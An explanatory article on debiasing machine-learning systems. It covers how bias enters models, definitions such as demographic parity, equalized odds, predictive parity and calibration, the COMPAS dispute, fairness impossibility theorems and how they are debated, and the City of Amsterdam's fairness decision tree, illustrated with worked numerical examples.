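# Debiasing AI systems: which fairness strategy to apply, whether bias should always be removed, and who decides what is fair

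## What does it mean to debias a machine-learning system?

Debiasing a machine-learning system means changing its data, training or outputs to reduce a measured difference in how it treats groups of people. Some systems make or inform decisions about individuals, such as who gets a loan, which defendants wait for trial in jail, and which patients get extra care. Others, such as translation programs and chatbots, produce text in which people appear as nurses, engineers or criminals. Researchers have proposed dozens of definitions of fairness for these systems, and programmers can now get many debiasing methods as ready-made software. *Applications and Challenges of Fairness APIs in Machine Learning Software* (2025) surveys how this software is used.

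A model of this kind learns from past cases. A lender, for instance, has a file on each earlier borrower that records income, credit history, postcode and whether the borrower repaid the loan. Repayment is the outcome, and the other entries are features. A learning algorithm searches these files for a rule that links features to outcomes, and the lender applies that rule to new applicants, whose outcomes are still unknown. The rule usually produces a score, and a cut-off turns the score into a decision.

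A machine-learning algorithm picks up whatever patterns help it predict. *Fairness and Machine Learning* (Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, 2023) gives two examples in its introduction, the association of smoking with cancer and the association of girls with pink. The first is knowledge and the second is a stereotype, but only a social or moral judgment separates them, and the algorithm cannot make that judgment. The same problem arises in translation. Turkish has a single pronoun for "he" and "she", so a program that translates from Turkish into English has to choose one. When researchers tested dozens of occupation words, they could predict the program's choice almost perfectly from the gender make-up of each occupation and a general tendency to use "he" when the sex is unknown.

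### How group differences enter a model

Differences between groups enter a model in several ways, and a fix for one may do nothing for another. Suresh and Guttag (2019), in *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*, imagine an engineer whose smile detector misses women's smiles more often than men's. She collects more photographs of women, and the detector improves. Her colleague's model, trained on human assessors' ratings of job candidates, predicts that few women are suitable. He also collects more records of women, but the predictions don't change because the new ratings come from the same sort of assessor as the old ones.

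A machine-learning system can pick up bias from history even when its data is complete and accurate, because the data may describe a world that people object to. In 2018, women ran 5% of Fortune 500 companies, so an image search for "CEO" that returned 5% women would have matched the facts. Google still changed its results to show more women.

Sampling can also introduce bias. About 45% of the pictures in ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million labelled images, came from the United States, compared with 1% from China and 2.1% from India. A classifier that learned from ImageNet did worse at recognising, say, a bridegroom in pictures from Pakistan or India. Suresh and Guttag note that proportional sampling doesn't fully fix this, since a group that makes up 5% of the population then supplies only 5% of the examples.

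Data can also have label bias, which means that the recorded outcome misstates the outcome of interest more for one group than for another. For example, a model meant to predict crime may be trained on arrest records. If officers patrol one neighbourhood more heavily, the same conduct leads to more arrests there, and the model will rate its residents as riskier.

The choice of what to predict can also introduce bias, even when the records are accurate. Health systems used a commercial algorithm to select patients for extra help, and it predicted the cost of their care rather than how ill they were. Because access to care was unequal, cost was a poor guide to illness, and Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019) estimated that correcting this disparity would raise Black patients' share of the extra help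 from 17.7% to 46.5%.

Finally, bias can come from how a system is used. Courts have applied tools that predict reoffending to decisions about sentence length, which the tools were not designed for. Use can also affect later training data. If police send more officers to the districts that a model rates as risky, they will make more arrests there, and the records of those arrests will be used in the next round of training.

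A *protected attribute* is a characteristic, such as race or sex, that law or ethics restricts as a basis for decisions. Fazelpour and Danks (2021), in *Algorithmic bias*, judge that deleting this attribute from the data almost never succeeds in debiasing a system. The remaining features include *proxies*, which are permitted variables that carry information about the protected attribute. A US zip code, for example, is a proxy for race. Many weak proxies together can be as informative as a strong one. A visit to one website may be only weak evidence of a person's sex, but a whole browsing history can reveal it fairly reliably.

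Deleting the proxies as well seldom solves the problem, because many of them are relevant to the decision. How long a person has been programming affects how qualified they are for a programming job, but it also correlates with gender. In medicine, leaving out the protected attribute can itself cause harm. Levels of HbA1c, a blood measure that doctors use to diagnose and monitor diabetes, appear to differ across ethnic groups and between the sexes, so a single model may not work well for any group. Many debiasing methods therefore explicitly use the protected attribute.

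### Two senses of "bias"

Much of the argument about biased algorithms confuses two senses of "bias". The neutral sense is a systematic departure from some standard, and the other is an accusation of unfair treatment. Danks and London (2017), in *Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems*, complained that writers switch between them without notice. The neutral sense is the more useful starting point because anyone who alleges bias must then name the standard, and whether the departure is wrong depends on that standard.

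Data can be unbiased by one standard and biased by another. *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (Mitchell, Potash and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes statistical bias, where the data misrepresent the world as it is, from societal bias, where the data accurately record objectionable social arrangements. If police could measure crime perfectly, their figures would have no statistical bias but would still reflect social conditions and how legislators had defined crime. Whether a measurement is biased also depends on what someone takes it to measure. *What does it really mean for an algorithm to be biased?*, in The Gradient, gives the example of an SAT score, which is an unbiased measure of how good a person is at taking the SAT but may be a biased measure of how well they would do at university.

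Research papers often skip this step. *Bias is a Math Problem, AI Bias is a Technical Problem* (2025), a review of ten years of work on bias in AI and language models, found that a large share of papers treat bias simply as something bad to remove. Of the papers it covered, 79.9% studied gender.

### Counting a model's errors

Most definitions of fairness compare groups on a few rates, all calculated from one small table. For example, a lender's model might assess 1,000 loan applicants and flag those it predicts will default. The numbers in this example are invented.

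| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would default | 400 | 100 | 500 |
| Would repay | 100 | 400 | 500 |
| Total | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |

The *base rate* is the share of the group that has the outcome being predicted, here 500 of 1,000, or 50%. The *false positive rate* is the share of people without the outcome whom the model flags, here 100 of the 500 who would repay, or 20%. The *false negative rate* is the share of people with the outcome whom the model misses, here 100 of the 500 who would default, or 20%. The *positive predictive value* is the share of flagged people who have the outcome, here 400 of 500, or 80%.

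The false positive rate is easy to confuse with the share of flags that are mistaken. Both happen to be 20% in this table, but the false positive rate divides the 100 mistakes by the number of people who would repay, while the share of mistaken flags divides them by the number of people the model flagged. With different numbers, the two can differ widely.

"Positive" means only that the model has flagged someone, which may be good or bad for that person. In a lending model that flags likely defaulters, a false positive denies a creditworthy applicant a loan. In a hiring model that flags promising candidates, a false positive gives an unsuitable person the job, while a false negative shuts out a good candidate. *Classification*, the textbook's chapter on these measures, calls this reversal a frequent source of confusion.

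A real lender also could not fill in the "Flagged" column if it refused everyone the model flagged, because it would never learn which of them would have repaid. Courts have the same problem with defendants they keep in jail. In practice, error rates therefore depend partly on assumptions about people whose outcomes nobody observed.

### Four definitions of group fairness

Suppose the table describes group *a*, and the lender also has applicants from group *b*. Let A be an applicant's group, Y the outcome (1 for default, 0 for repayment) and Ŷ the model's decision (1 for a flag). The vertical bar in P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) means "among", so the expression is the share of group *a* that the model flags.

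*Demographic parity* holds when the model flags, or selects, each group at the same rate:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = b)

Demographic parity requires a model that flags half of group *a* to flag half of group *b* too, whatever *b*'s base rate. The criterion suits people who think every group has an equal claim to what is on offer, and also people who distrust the recorded outcomes, Y, since the formula doesn't use them. But because it ignores Y, a company could choose carefully among applicants from one group and carelessly among those from another, at equal rates, and still pass. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) adds that when base rates differ, demographic parity rules out even a model that predicts every outcome correctly.

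Their own proposal was *equalized odds*, under which the false positive rate and the false negative rate are each the same across groups:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = b), for y = 0 and y = 1

With y = 0, the formula equalizes false positive rates. With y = 1, it equalizes the share of defaulters who are correctly flagged, and therefore also the share who are missed (the false negative rate). In group *b*, the model must therefore wrongly flag 20% of those who would repay and miss 20% of those who would default. Mitchell and colleagues associate this criterion with the people being judged, because an applicant who would repay wants the same chance of a loan as any other applicant who would repay. The criterion depends on recorded outcomes, so if the records overstate default in one group, the model's measured error rates can be equal even when its true error rates are not.

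The lender sees things from the other end. At the moment of decision it knows the flag and not the outcome, and it wants a flag to mean the same thing whoever receives it. That is *predictive parity*, an equal positive predictive value in each group:

P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, A = a) = P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, A = b)

In group *b*, 80% of the people the model flags must be people who would default. In 2016, people publicly disputed whether to judge COMPAS, a tool that scores US defendants' risk of reoffending, by this definition or by equal error rates.

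*Calibration* applies the same idea to the score, before any cut-off. If R is the score, then for every value r:

P(Y = 1 | R = r, A = a) = P(Y = 1 | R = r, A = b)

A score is calibrated across groups if people with the same score default equally often in each group. A stricter version also requires the score to match the true default rate, so that 70% of the people who score 0.7 default. A model that predicts well usually comes close to calibration without special effort if group membership can be inferred from the features.

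Calibration doesn't guarantee predictive parity, though Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, remarks that the two look very similar. Suppose every flagged applicant scores either 0.6 or 0.9, and in both groups 60% of those at 0.6 and 90% of those at 0.9 would default. If group *a* has 100 flagged people at each score, 150 of the 200 would default, or 75%. If group *b* has 150 at 0.6 and 50 at 0.9, 135 of the 200 would default, or 67.5%. A flag is therefore weaker evidence of default in group *b*, even though the scores are equally accurate for both groups.

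All four criteria compare group averages, so an individual can have grounds for complaint even when a system meets them. In *Fairness Through Awareness*, Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011) proposed *individual fairness*, the rule that a system should treat similar people similarly. Applying this rule requires a measure of how similar two people are for the task at hand, and Dwork and colleagues admit that justifying such a measure is among the hardest parts of their scheme.

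### What the methods leave open

Engineers can intervene at three points:

- Before training, they can reweight or alter the records.
- During training, they can add a fairness requirement to the goal that the algorithm optimizes.
- After training, they can adjust the model's outputs, for example with a different cut-off for each group.

Fazelpour and Danks describe the usual way to debias a system as a two-stage strategy of picking a mathematical measure of fairness, then reducing the gap it reveals. Each stage presupposes some decisions that can't be made mathematically. Chouldechova writes that fairness is "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one".

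Debiasing a machine-learning system involves choosing a definition of fairness, at what point to intervene, and how much accuracy to give up, if any. The right strategy depends on how the system is used. Predictions that ignore group membership may make sense in hiring, where the law restricts the use of sex and ethnicity, but may be dangerous in a clinic, where the same attributes can help a doctor interpret symptoms.

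Whether to remove a bias depends on what the system is used for. Word embeddings, which represent words as lists of numbers learned from large amounts of text, place male names closer to words about careers and female names closer to words about the home. A recruiter who uses them to screen résumés has good reason to remove that association, but a scholar counting male and female characters in three centuries of novels, in The Gradient's example, would lose evidence of the bias by removing it.

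Suresh and Guttag observe that in predictive policing, the police may care most about a low false negative rate because they don't want to miss dangerous people, while the communities under surveillance may care most about a low false positive rate. Moving the cut-off to lower one rate generally raises the other, and the table of errors doesn't show whether the police, the residents, the developer or a legislature should set it.

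## Why can one system not meet every definition of fairness?

The best-known conflict between definitions of fairness concerns COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores US defendants' risk of reoffending. In May 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. Northpointe, the tool's developer, disputed this, relying on a different definition of fairness. Within a year, researchers proved that COMPAS could not have met both definitions, because Black and white defendants in the records reoffended at different rates and the tool's predictions were far from perfect.

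### The dispute over COMPAS

COMPAS gives each defendant a score from 1 to 10, based on answers to a questionnaire. Northpointe labels scores of 1 to 4 low risk, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. ProPublica obtained the scores from Broward County, Florida, which uses them mainly to decide whom to release before trial, and matched them with later criminal records. It counted a medium or high score as a flag and a new arrest within two years as reoffending, although arrests are an imperfect record of crime. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* gives these results:

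| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Did not reoffend, not flagged | 990 | 1,139 |
| Did not reoffend, flagged | 805 | 349 |
| Reoffended, not flagged | 532 | 461 |
| Reoffended, flagged | 1,369 | 505 |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Positive predictive value | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica stressed the error rates. Among people who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to get a medium or high score. Among people who did reoffend, white defendants were far more likely to get a low score.

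Northpointe's *Response to ProPublica* "unequivocally rejects" the conclusion of racial bias. The company's case rested on predictive parity, meaning that flagged defendants were about equally likely to reoffend whether they were Black or white (63% and 59% in ProPublica's own table). Other researchers found that COMPAS was also calibrated. ProPublica answered that COMPAS might serve its customers, mainly judges, but that it looks very different to the defendants it wrongly classifies as future criminals.

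Chouldechova found that a large gap in error rates remained at a higher cut-off than ProPublica's, which some critics had called too low. The gap also remained among defendants with few prior offences. Even after she adjusted for age, sex, criminal record and the seriousness of the charge, the odds of being flagged were 1.72 times as high for Black defendants who did not reoffend as for white defendants who did not.

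The data had a more serious problem. According to *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019), ProPublica assembled its records incorrectly, which raised the two-year reoffending rate in its data from 36.2% to 45.1%. This mistake inflates the positive predictive values in the table but has little effect on the error rates, so ProPublica's main finding still holds.

### How the rates constrain each other

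Chouldechova traced the gap in error rates to the difference in base rates, which were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants in ProPublica's data. Her argument relies only on how the rates are defined.

Take a group of N people with base rate p, so that pN of them have the outcome. The model catches all of these except the share it misses, which gives the number of true positives:

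TP = (1 − FNR) × pN

If FP is the number of false positives, the positive predictive value (PPV) is TP / (TP + FP). Solving for FP gives:

FP = TP × (1 − PPV) / PPV

The false positive rate divides FP by the (1 − p)N people who do not have the outcome. Putting the pieces together, N cancels:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

This holds for any model or human judge that correctly flags at least one person. If two groups have the same PPV and false negative rate (FNR), the last two factors are equal across the groups, so their false positive rates (FPR) must differ whenever their base rates do.

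In the previous section, the lender's group *a* had 1,000 applicants, half of whom would default. The PPV for this group was 80% and the false negative rate was 20%. Suppose group *b* has the same two rates and also has 1,000 applicants, but only 20% of these applicants would default.

| | Group *a* | Group *b* |
|---|---|---|
| Would default | 500 | 200 |
| Would default, flagged | 400 | 160 |
| Would repay | 500 | 800 |
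| Would repay, flagged | 100 | 40 |
| Positive predictive value | 80% | 80% |
| False negative rate | 20% | 20% |
| False positive rate | 20% | 5% |

The factor p/(1 − p) is 1 in group *a* and 0.25 in group *b*, so the false positive rate is four times as high in group *a*. A creditworthy applicant from group *a* is four times as likely to be denied a loan as one from group *b*, even though a flag is equally reliable in both groups.

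The lender can move the inequality elsewhere, but it can't get rid of it. Chouldechova lists three options:

- It can keep PPV and false negative rates equal and let false positive rates differ, as in the table.
- It can keep PPV and false positive rates equal and let false negative rates differ. To bring group *a* down to a false positive rate of 5%, it may wrongly flag only 25 people. If 80% of flags are still to be correct, it can then catch only 100 of the 500 defaulters, and the false negative rate jumps from 20% to 80%.
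- It can keep both error rates equal and let PPV differ. With both rates at 20%, it would flag 160 defaulters and 160 good payers in group *b*. A flag there would be right half the time, compared with 80% in group *a*.

The same arithmetic applies to COMPAS. If its PPV and false negative rate had been the same for Black defendants as for white ones, its false positive rate for Black defendants would still have been about 38%, against 23% for white defendants. The base rates alone would have produced much of the gap ProPublica found. Chouldechova calculates that closing the gap while keeping the predictive values equal would have required failing to flag around 70% of the Black defendants who reoffended.

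### The theorem for risk scores

Judges often see a score rather than a yes-or-no flag. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores, using three conditions:

- *Calibration within groups*: the score is calibrated in the stricter sense, so that it matches the true rate of the outcome in each group.
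- *Balance for the negative class*: people without the outcome have the same average score in both groups.
- *Balance for the positive class*: people with the outcome have the same average score in both groups.

Each condition has an obvious appeal. If a score isn't calibrated within groups, a judge has a reason to treat two people with the same score differently because of their race. If scores aren't balanced for the negative class, people in one group who will not reoffend get higher scores than those in the other, despite doing nothing to deserve them.

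The theorem is that a score can meet all three conditions only if the groups have equal base rates or the features allow perfect prediction. The proof is short. Let x be the average score of people without the outcome and y the average score of people with it. Calibration means that the scores in a group add up to the number of people in it who have the outcome. For a group with base rate p, therefore:

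(1 − p)x + py = p

This rearranges to x = p/(1 − p) × (1 − y). The two balance conditions require x and y to be the same in both groups. With a base rate of 50%, x = 1 − y, and with a base rate of 20%, x = 0.25 × (1 − y). Both equations can hold only if y = 1 and x = 0, so everyone with the outcome scores 1 and everyone else scores 0. If the base rates are equal, the two equations are identical and the conditions no longer conflict. A lender could then meet all three conditions by giving every applicant the same score, but that score wouldn't help it choose among them.

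The conflict between fairness definitions has slightly more exceptions for yes-or-no decisions. Smola and Smola (2026) show in *The Pokémon Theorem* that, when base rates differ between groups, a model can have equal error rates and equal predictive values only if it makes no correct flags or no false ones. These are the exact exceptions to Chouldechova's result. A lender that flagged only applicants who were certain to default could meet both definitions, even if it missed half the defaulters in each group.

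Demographic parity conflicts with equal error rates when base rates differ. The share of a group that the model flags is p × (1 − FNR) + (1 − p) × FPR. If both error rates are 20%, the lender flags 50% of group *a* and 32% of group *b*. With equal error rates and unequal base rates, the shares can match only if the model flags defaulters and good payers equally often, which would make its flags useless for predicting default. Demographic parity also conflicts with calibration, because calibrated scores must average to each group's base rate. Researchers working on educational and employment tests had found conflicts of this kind by the 1970s.

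Smola and Smola go further and prove that no finite list of criteria is enough to establish that a system is fair. If the two groups' data differ in any way, a system may pass every test on the list and still fail a test that is not on it, even when base rates are equal. However, they count any statistical comparison between the groups as a criterion, and many statistical differences would give nobody grounds for complaint.

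### How much room is left in practice

The theorems concern exact equality, but few people would call a lender unfair because its error rates differed between groups by one percentage point. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved an approximate version, in which a score can nearly meet their three conditions only if base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect. How restrictive this result is depends a good deal on how large a difference "nearly" allows.

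Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023), in *The Possibility of Fairness*, listed combinations of false positive rate, false negative rate and positive predictive value for two groups, in steps of one percentage point, and counted those consistent with the groups' base rates. When they required all three measures to be exactly equal across the groups, solutions existed only for equal base rates. When they allowed differences of up to five points, they found many solutions for base-rate gaps of up to about 20 points, and more when the base rates were close to 50%.

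They then used five real datasets covering exams, loans, diabetes and census-type records. For each combination of outcome and protected attribute, they searched for a group of people to select that would approximately equalize all three measures without lowering PPV, and found one in 29 of 32 cases. With long travel time as the outcome and race as the protected attribute, the search succeeded for selections of 5% to 55% of the people, despite a base-rate gap of more than 20 points. The search failed for two Ukrainian school exams. In one of them, the gap between the sexes was only 6.4 points, but the outcome was rare, at 4.3% for female and 10.7% for male students.

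This evidence is weaker than it may look, because Bell and colleagues' program picked people from records that already included their outcomes. The program showed that a suitable selection existed, but a lender who has to predict the outcomes may have no way of finding it. Bell and colleagues leave open how to find a model that would make such a selection.

A bound in Smola and Smola's paper helps to reconcile the optimistic and pessimistic results. Suppose a score is calibrated in both groups, and its average for people with the same outcome differs between the groups by at most ε. Then, in each group:

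average distance between score and outcome ≤ ε / (difference in base rates)

The outcome here is 0 or 1. With ε at 0.05 and a base-rate gap of 10 points, the average distance between score and outcome can be as large as 0.5. A lender could achieve that by giving everyone a score of 0.5, so the bound excludes almost nothing. With a gap of 30 points, as between the lender's two groups, the average distance can be no larger than about 0.17, and few predictions about human behaviour are that accurate. A small tolerance can therefore resolve the conflict only when base rates are close.

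Better predictions also help. Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, consider scores that are calibrated for the population as a whole, though not necessarily for each group. They show that a weighted sum of the miscalibration between groups and the two kinds of imbalance equals:

mean squared error × (group's share of people with the outcome − its share of people without it)

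In the lender's case, group *a* supplies 500 of the 700 defaulters, or 71%, and 500 of the 1,300 good payers, or 38%. The total is therefore about a third of the squared error, and halving the squared error would halve the total. Elzayn and Goldin call this total the "unfairness budget", and found in experiments that many debiasing methods mostly swap one kind of unfairness for another. Methods that reduced accuracy tended to increase the total. However, a group's disadvantage on one measure can cancel its advantage on another, so a small total doesn't guarantee that each gap is small.

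A developer can also apply different criteria at different stages. Elzayn and Goldin note that Reich and Vijaykumar showed in 2020 that a calibrated score can be compatible with equal error rates in the decisions based on it. Chouldechova's identity still applies, so with unequal base rates the flags will have different predictive values across groups.

All of these results assume that base rates are fixed. Penn and Patty (2026), in *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior*, ask what happens when people change their behavior in response to the system. In their model, an authority first equalizes the error rates between two groups, adding some randomness to its decisions where necessary. It then adjusts the penalty or reward in each group until both groups comply with the rules at the same rate. This makes the base rates equal, so predictive parity holds too. However, the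 same decision may then bring, for example, a larger fine for a member of one group than for a member of the other. This approach could only work where incentives affect the outcome, as with tax compliance, and would do little for a model that predicts an inherited disease.

### Does fairness require all of the criteria?

The theorems would make fairness impossible only if fairness required all of the conflicting criteria. Kleinberg and colleagues say explicitly that they are not recommending how to settle the conflicts, and the proofs give no reason to prefer calibration to equal error rates or the reverse. Several philosophers have argued that the conflict is less troubling than it looks because fairness does not require some of the criteria.

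Brian Hedden makes this argument in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021) with a case about coins. Each person holds a coin labelled with its true chance of landing heads, and chance alone determines which of two rooms each person enters. An algorithm reads the label, uses it as the score, and predicts heads if the chance is above one half. Nobody could predict better, and the algorithm takes no notice of the rooms. Hedden concludes that it is plainly fair to everyone. Here is a version with invented numbers, assuming that each kind of coin lands heads exactly as often as expected:

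| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Coins (chance of heads) | 60 at 0.8, 40 at 0.05 | 50 at 0.6, 50 at 0.4 |
| Land heads | 50 | 50 |
| Predicted heads | 60 | 50 |
| False positive rate | 24% | 40% |
| False negative rate | 4% | 40% |
| Positive predictive value | 80% | 60% |

The algorithm violates demographic parity, equalized odds and predictive parity, even though the base rates are equal. It satisfies only calibration within groups. If the algorithm is fair, none of the violated criteria is necessary for fairness. Hedden doesn't claim that calibration is enough to make an algorithm fair, and he allows that people may use a fair prediction unjustly.

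Viganò and colleagues replied in *People Are Not Coins* (2022) that most real predictions are unlike the coin case. The label on a coin gives that coin's own chance of landing heads, whereas a tool like COMPAS estimates a person's risk from the records of other people. The features it uses may be more informative about one group than another, and people in the group it predicts less well could reasonably complain about that. This complaint can't arise in the coin case because every label is correct. Hedden could answer that the unfairness lies in the poor evidence, and that unequal error rates are at most a symptom of it. But an auditor who can't see people's true chances may need those error rates to detect the unfairness.

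In *Fairness in Machine Learning* (2021), Robert Long argues that equality of false positive rates doesn't track anything about fairness. One problem is that a group's false positive rate depends on who else is in the group. In the lender's example, 100 of group *a*'s 500 good payers lose a loan by mistake. Suppose another 1,500 people from group *a* apply, all so clearly creditworthy that the lender approves every one. The false positive rate in group *a* drops from 20% to 5%, the same as in group *b*, even though the original applicants are no better off and the lender decides in the same way as before.

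That example is a good reason not to read a group's false positive rate as each member's personal risk of a mistake, but a less persuasive reason to ignore the rate. The 100 people still lost their loans wrongly, and if such mistakes fall mainly on one group, its members may care whatever the cause. Calibration can also mislead. A lender that ignored everything it knew about applicants from group *b* and scored them all at 0.2 would be calibrated for that group but would treat the group's best applicants badly.

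Deborah Hellman, a legal scholar, defends comparing errors between groups in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (2020). She argues that predictive parity concerns what a judge ought to believe about a defendant, while fairness usually concerns what the judge ought to do. Someone who turns a score into a decision has to weigh the harm of jailing a person who would not reoffend against the harm of releasing one who would. Hellman therefore looks at the ratio of false positives to false negatives. If it differs between groups, the system may be balancing those harms differently for each. She treats a difference as a reason to suspect unfairness, but doesn't think it is unfair by itself.

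ProPublica's table lists 805 false positives and 532 false negatives for Black defendants, a ratio of about 1.5 to 1. For white defendants it lists 349 and 461, or about 0.8 to 1. At this cut-off, COMPAS's errors more often overstated risk for Black defendants and understated it for white defendants. Hellman's test, which compares these ratios, is also different from equalized odds. The lender makes 100 errors of each kind in group *a* and 40 of each in group *b*, so the ratio is 1 to 1 in both groups, although the false positive rates are 20% and 5%.

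Hedden's coins are a problem for anyone who thinks that unequal error ratios are unfair in themselves. In the invented version, room A has 12 false positives and 2 false negatives, while room B has 20 of each, yet the algorithm is unfair to nobody. Hellman can accept this, since she claims only that the difference in ratios is evidence of unfairness. Her separation of belief from action is more open to question. Kleinberg and colleagues argued that without calibration, a judge who knows that the same score means different risks in different groups has an incentive to treat those groups differently, so it is hard to separate what a judge should believe from what the judge will do.

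## How should a definition of fairness be chosen for a given use?

An imperfect model can't meet every definition of fairness when base rates differ between groups, so whoever builds or buys one has to choose. A sensible choice starts with the harm a mistake does to the person being judged. If a decision punishes people, as jailing a defendant does, those wrongly flagged mainly have reason to complain, so the false positive rate is the natural rate to compare across groups. If a decision helps people, as extra medical care does, those the model misses mainly have reason to complain, so the false negative rate matters more.

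Many decisions can do both. For these cases, *Fairness vs Performance* (2026) describes a small table that gives a value to each combination of decision and outcome from the affected person's point of view. For a loan, the table has four entries, because the lender may approve or refuse and the applicant would either repay or default. Filling it in takes judgment about people's lives, but afterwards anyone can average the values for each group and compare the averages. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) recommends a similar exercise for fairness audits because it exposes the moral assumptions behind each criterion. Demographic parity, for example, guarantees two groups the same average benefit only if a loan does as much good for a borrower who defaults as for one who repays.

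Scarcity also matters when choosing a definition of fairness. If a city can give grants to only one in ten qualified households, the dispute is mostly about who gets them.

Error rates also depend on the recorded outcomes, so anyone who distrusts the record has reason to distrust the error rates. Even accurately recorded outcomes can result from injustice. If group *a* defaults more often because employers underpay its members, the defaults are real, but the lender still has to decide whether they are a fair basis for lending decisions.

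### Amsterdam's fairness tree

The City of Amsterdam's *The Fairness Handbook* (2022) turns several of these considerations into a decision tree. The tree comes from the University of Chicago, where researchers developed it for Aequitas, an open-source toolkit for auditing models. The user answers a series of questions, and each route ends at a metric to compare across groups:

1. Is the concern representation (whom the model selects) or errors (whom it gets wrong)? A user who answers "representation" chooses between equal numbers from each group and numbers in proportion to group size, which is demographic parity, and stops there.
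2. Does the user trust the labels, meaning the recorded outcomes? If not, the route ends at *counterfactual fairness*, which requires that a person would have got the same decision had they belonged to another group.
3. Is the intervention punitive or assistive?
4. If it is assistive, can it reach most people with need, or only a small fraction? For a small fraction, the route ends at *recall*, the share of people with need who get help.
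5. On all remaining routes, whose risk of a mistake matters most? With a punitive intervention, the user can choose everyone in the group, the people who receive the intervention, or the people who don't warrant it. With an assistive one, the options are everyone in the group, the people who go without help, or the people who need it.

The last question determines what to divide the mistakes by.

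### A fraud inspection

Suppose a city wants a model to pick welfare recipients to investigate for fraud, as Amsterdam later did. The user chooses errors over representation, trusts the labels, and classes an investigation as punitive because it harms innocent people. Three metrics remain. In this invented example, the model catches half the fraud in each group:

| | Group *a* | Group *b* |
|---|---|---|
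| People | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Committed fraud | 200 | 50 |
| Committed fraud, flagged | 100 | 25 |
| Innocent, flagged | 80 | 95 |
| Innocent people flagged, as a share of the whole group | 8% | 9.5% |
| Innocent people flagged, as a share of everyone flagged | 44% | 79% |
| Innocent people flagged, as a share of all innocent people | 10% | 10% |

A user who cares most about innocent people ends at the last row, the false positive rate, and finds the model fair. A user who cares most about the people under investigation ends one row higher, at the *false discovery rate*, and finds that those investigated in group *b* are far more likely to be innocent. Choosing between these priorities is a value judgment. The City of Amsterdam notes that the false discovery rate has a practical advantage because a city can calculate it from the cases it investigated. The false positive rate also requires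 knowing who was innocent among the people nobody investigated.

Trusting the labels was also a judgment. The handbook advises that users can generally trust the labels in most datasets, but this advice fits fraud records poorly because they come from past investigations. If officials used to check one group more often, they will have recorded more of its fraud.

### A scarce benefit

The handbook's example of an assistive intervention is a subsidy that reaches only some of the people who qualify. Here the user chooses errors, trusts the labels, answers "assistive" and "small fraction", and ends at recall. Suppose a city has 60 grants. Group *a* has 1,000 applicants, of whom 500 qualify, and group *b* has 500 applicants, of whom 100 qualify. Even if every grant goes to someone who qualifies, the criterion makes a large difference:

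| Criterion | Grants to *a* | Grants to *b* | Recall in *a* | Recall in *b* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal recall | 50 | 10 | 10% | 10% |
| Demographic parity | 40 | 20 | 8% | 20% |
| Equal numbers | 30 | 30 | 6% | 30% |

The first question involved the main value judgment. Equal recall distributes the grants by recorded need, which seems right if the qualifying rules measure need well. Someone who thinks officials wrote the rules with group *a*'s circumstances in mind might prefer demographic parity.

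The question about scarcity makes less difference than it appears to. Recall is one minus the false negative rate, so two groups with equal recall also have equal false negative rates. The choice between the two measures matters only when the groups differ and someone has to judge how large the difference is. Under demographic parity, recall is 20% in group *b* and 8% in group *a*, which is two and a half times as high, whereas the false negative rates of 80% and 92% look fairly close.

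### A loan

Loans are harder to place in the tree. The handbook uses them as an example for both answers to the tree's first question, as a good to which groups should have equal access and as a decision in which a bank may wrongly refuse women more often than men.

Suppose a lender chooses to compare errors, trusts its repayment records, counts a loan as assistance, and can lend to most creditworthy applicants. If it also cares most about people with need, which here has to mean creditworthy applicants, these choices lead to the false negative rate. "Positive" now means approval, so this rate is the share of creditworthy applicants the lender refuses. The same share was the false positive rate when the lender was flagging likely defaulters. The earlier lender that wrongly refused 20% of good payers in each group would pass this test, although it approved 50% of group *a* and 68% of group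 *b*.

It is doubtful that a loan counts as assistance, since a loan that someone can't repay may ruin them. Suppose the lender chose demographic parity instead and raised its approvals in group *a* from 500 to 680, picking the extra 180 people at random from the 500 it had flagged. Four in five flagged applicants would default, so 36 of the new borrowers would repay and 144 would not. If a default harms a borrower more than a quarter as much as a repaid loan benefits them, the extra lending leaves group *a* worse off overall.

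The handbook also describes equalized odds, which is not in the tree, as suitable for both punitive and assistive interventions. It seems to fit loans better than any definition in the tree, because it covers both wrongful refusals and loans to people who can't repay.

### Trusting the data or assuming that groups are alike

One theory of fairness depends on the tree's question about labels. In *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016) separate what a decision-maker would like to know about people (the *construct space*) from what it can measure (the *observed space*). A college might want to admit students with grit, meaning perseverance towards a goal, but it can see only their scores on a survey about grit. The *decision space* contains the possible results, such as admission or rejection.

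They define fairness as a relation between the construct space and the decision space. If x and y are two people, f(x) and f(y) are the decisions about them, and d is the distance within a space, a process is fair when:

d(x, y) ≤ ε implies d(f(x), f(y)) ≤ ε′

This is a form of individual fairness. The tolerance ε sets how alike two people must be for the condition to apply, and ε′ sets how alike the decisions about them must then be. The college can't check this condition because it can't observe grit, so it has to make an assumption.

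One possible assumption, called *what you see is what you get*, is that measurement barely changes how much people differ from one another, so two applicants with similar survey scores also have similar grit. A college is then fair if it treats applicants with similar scores alike. Friedler and colleagues show that without this assumption, nobody can guarantee fairness as they define it.
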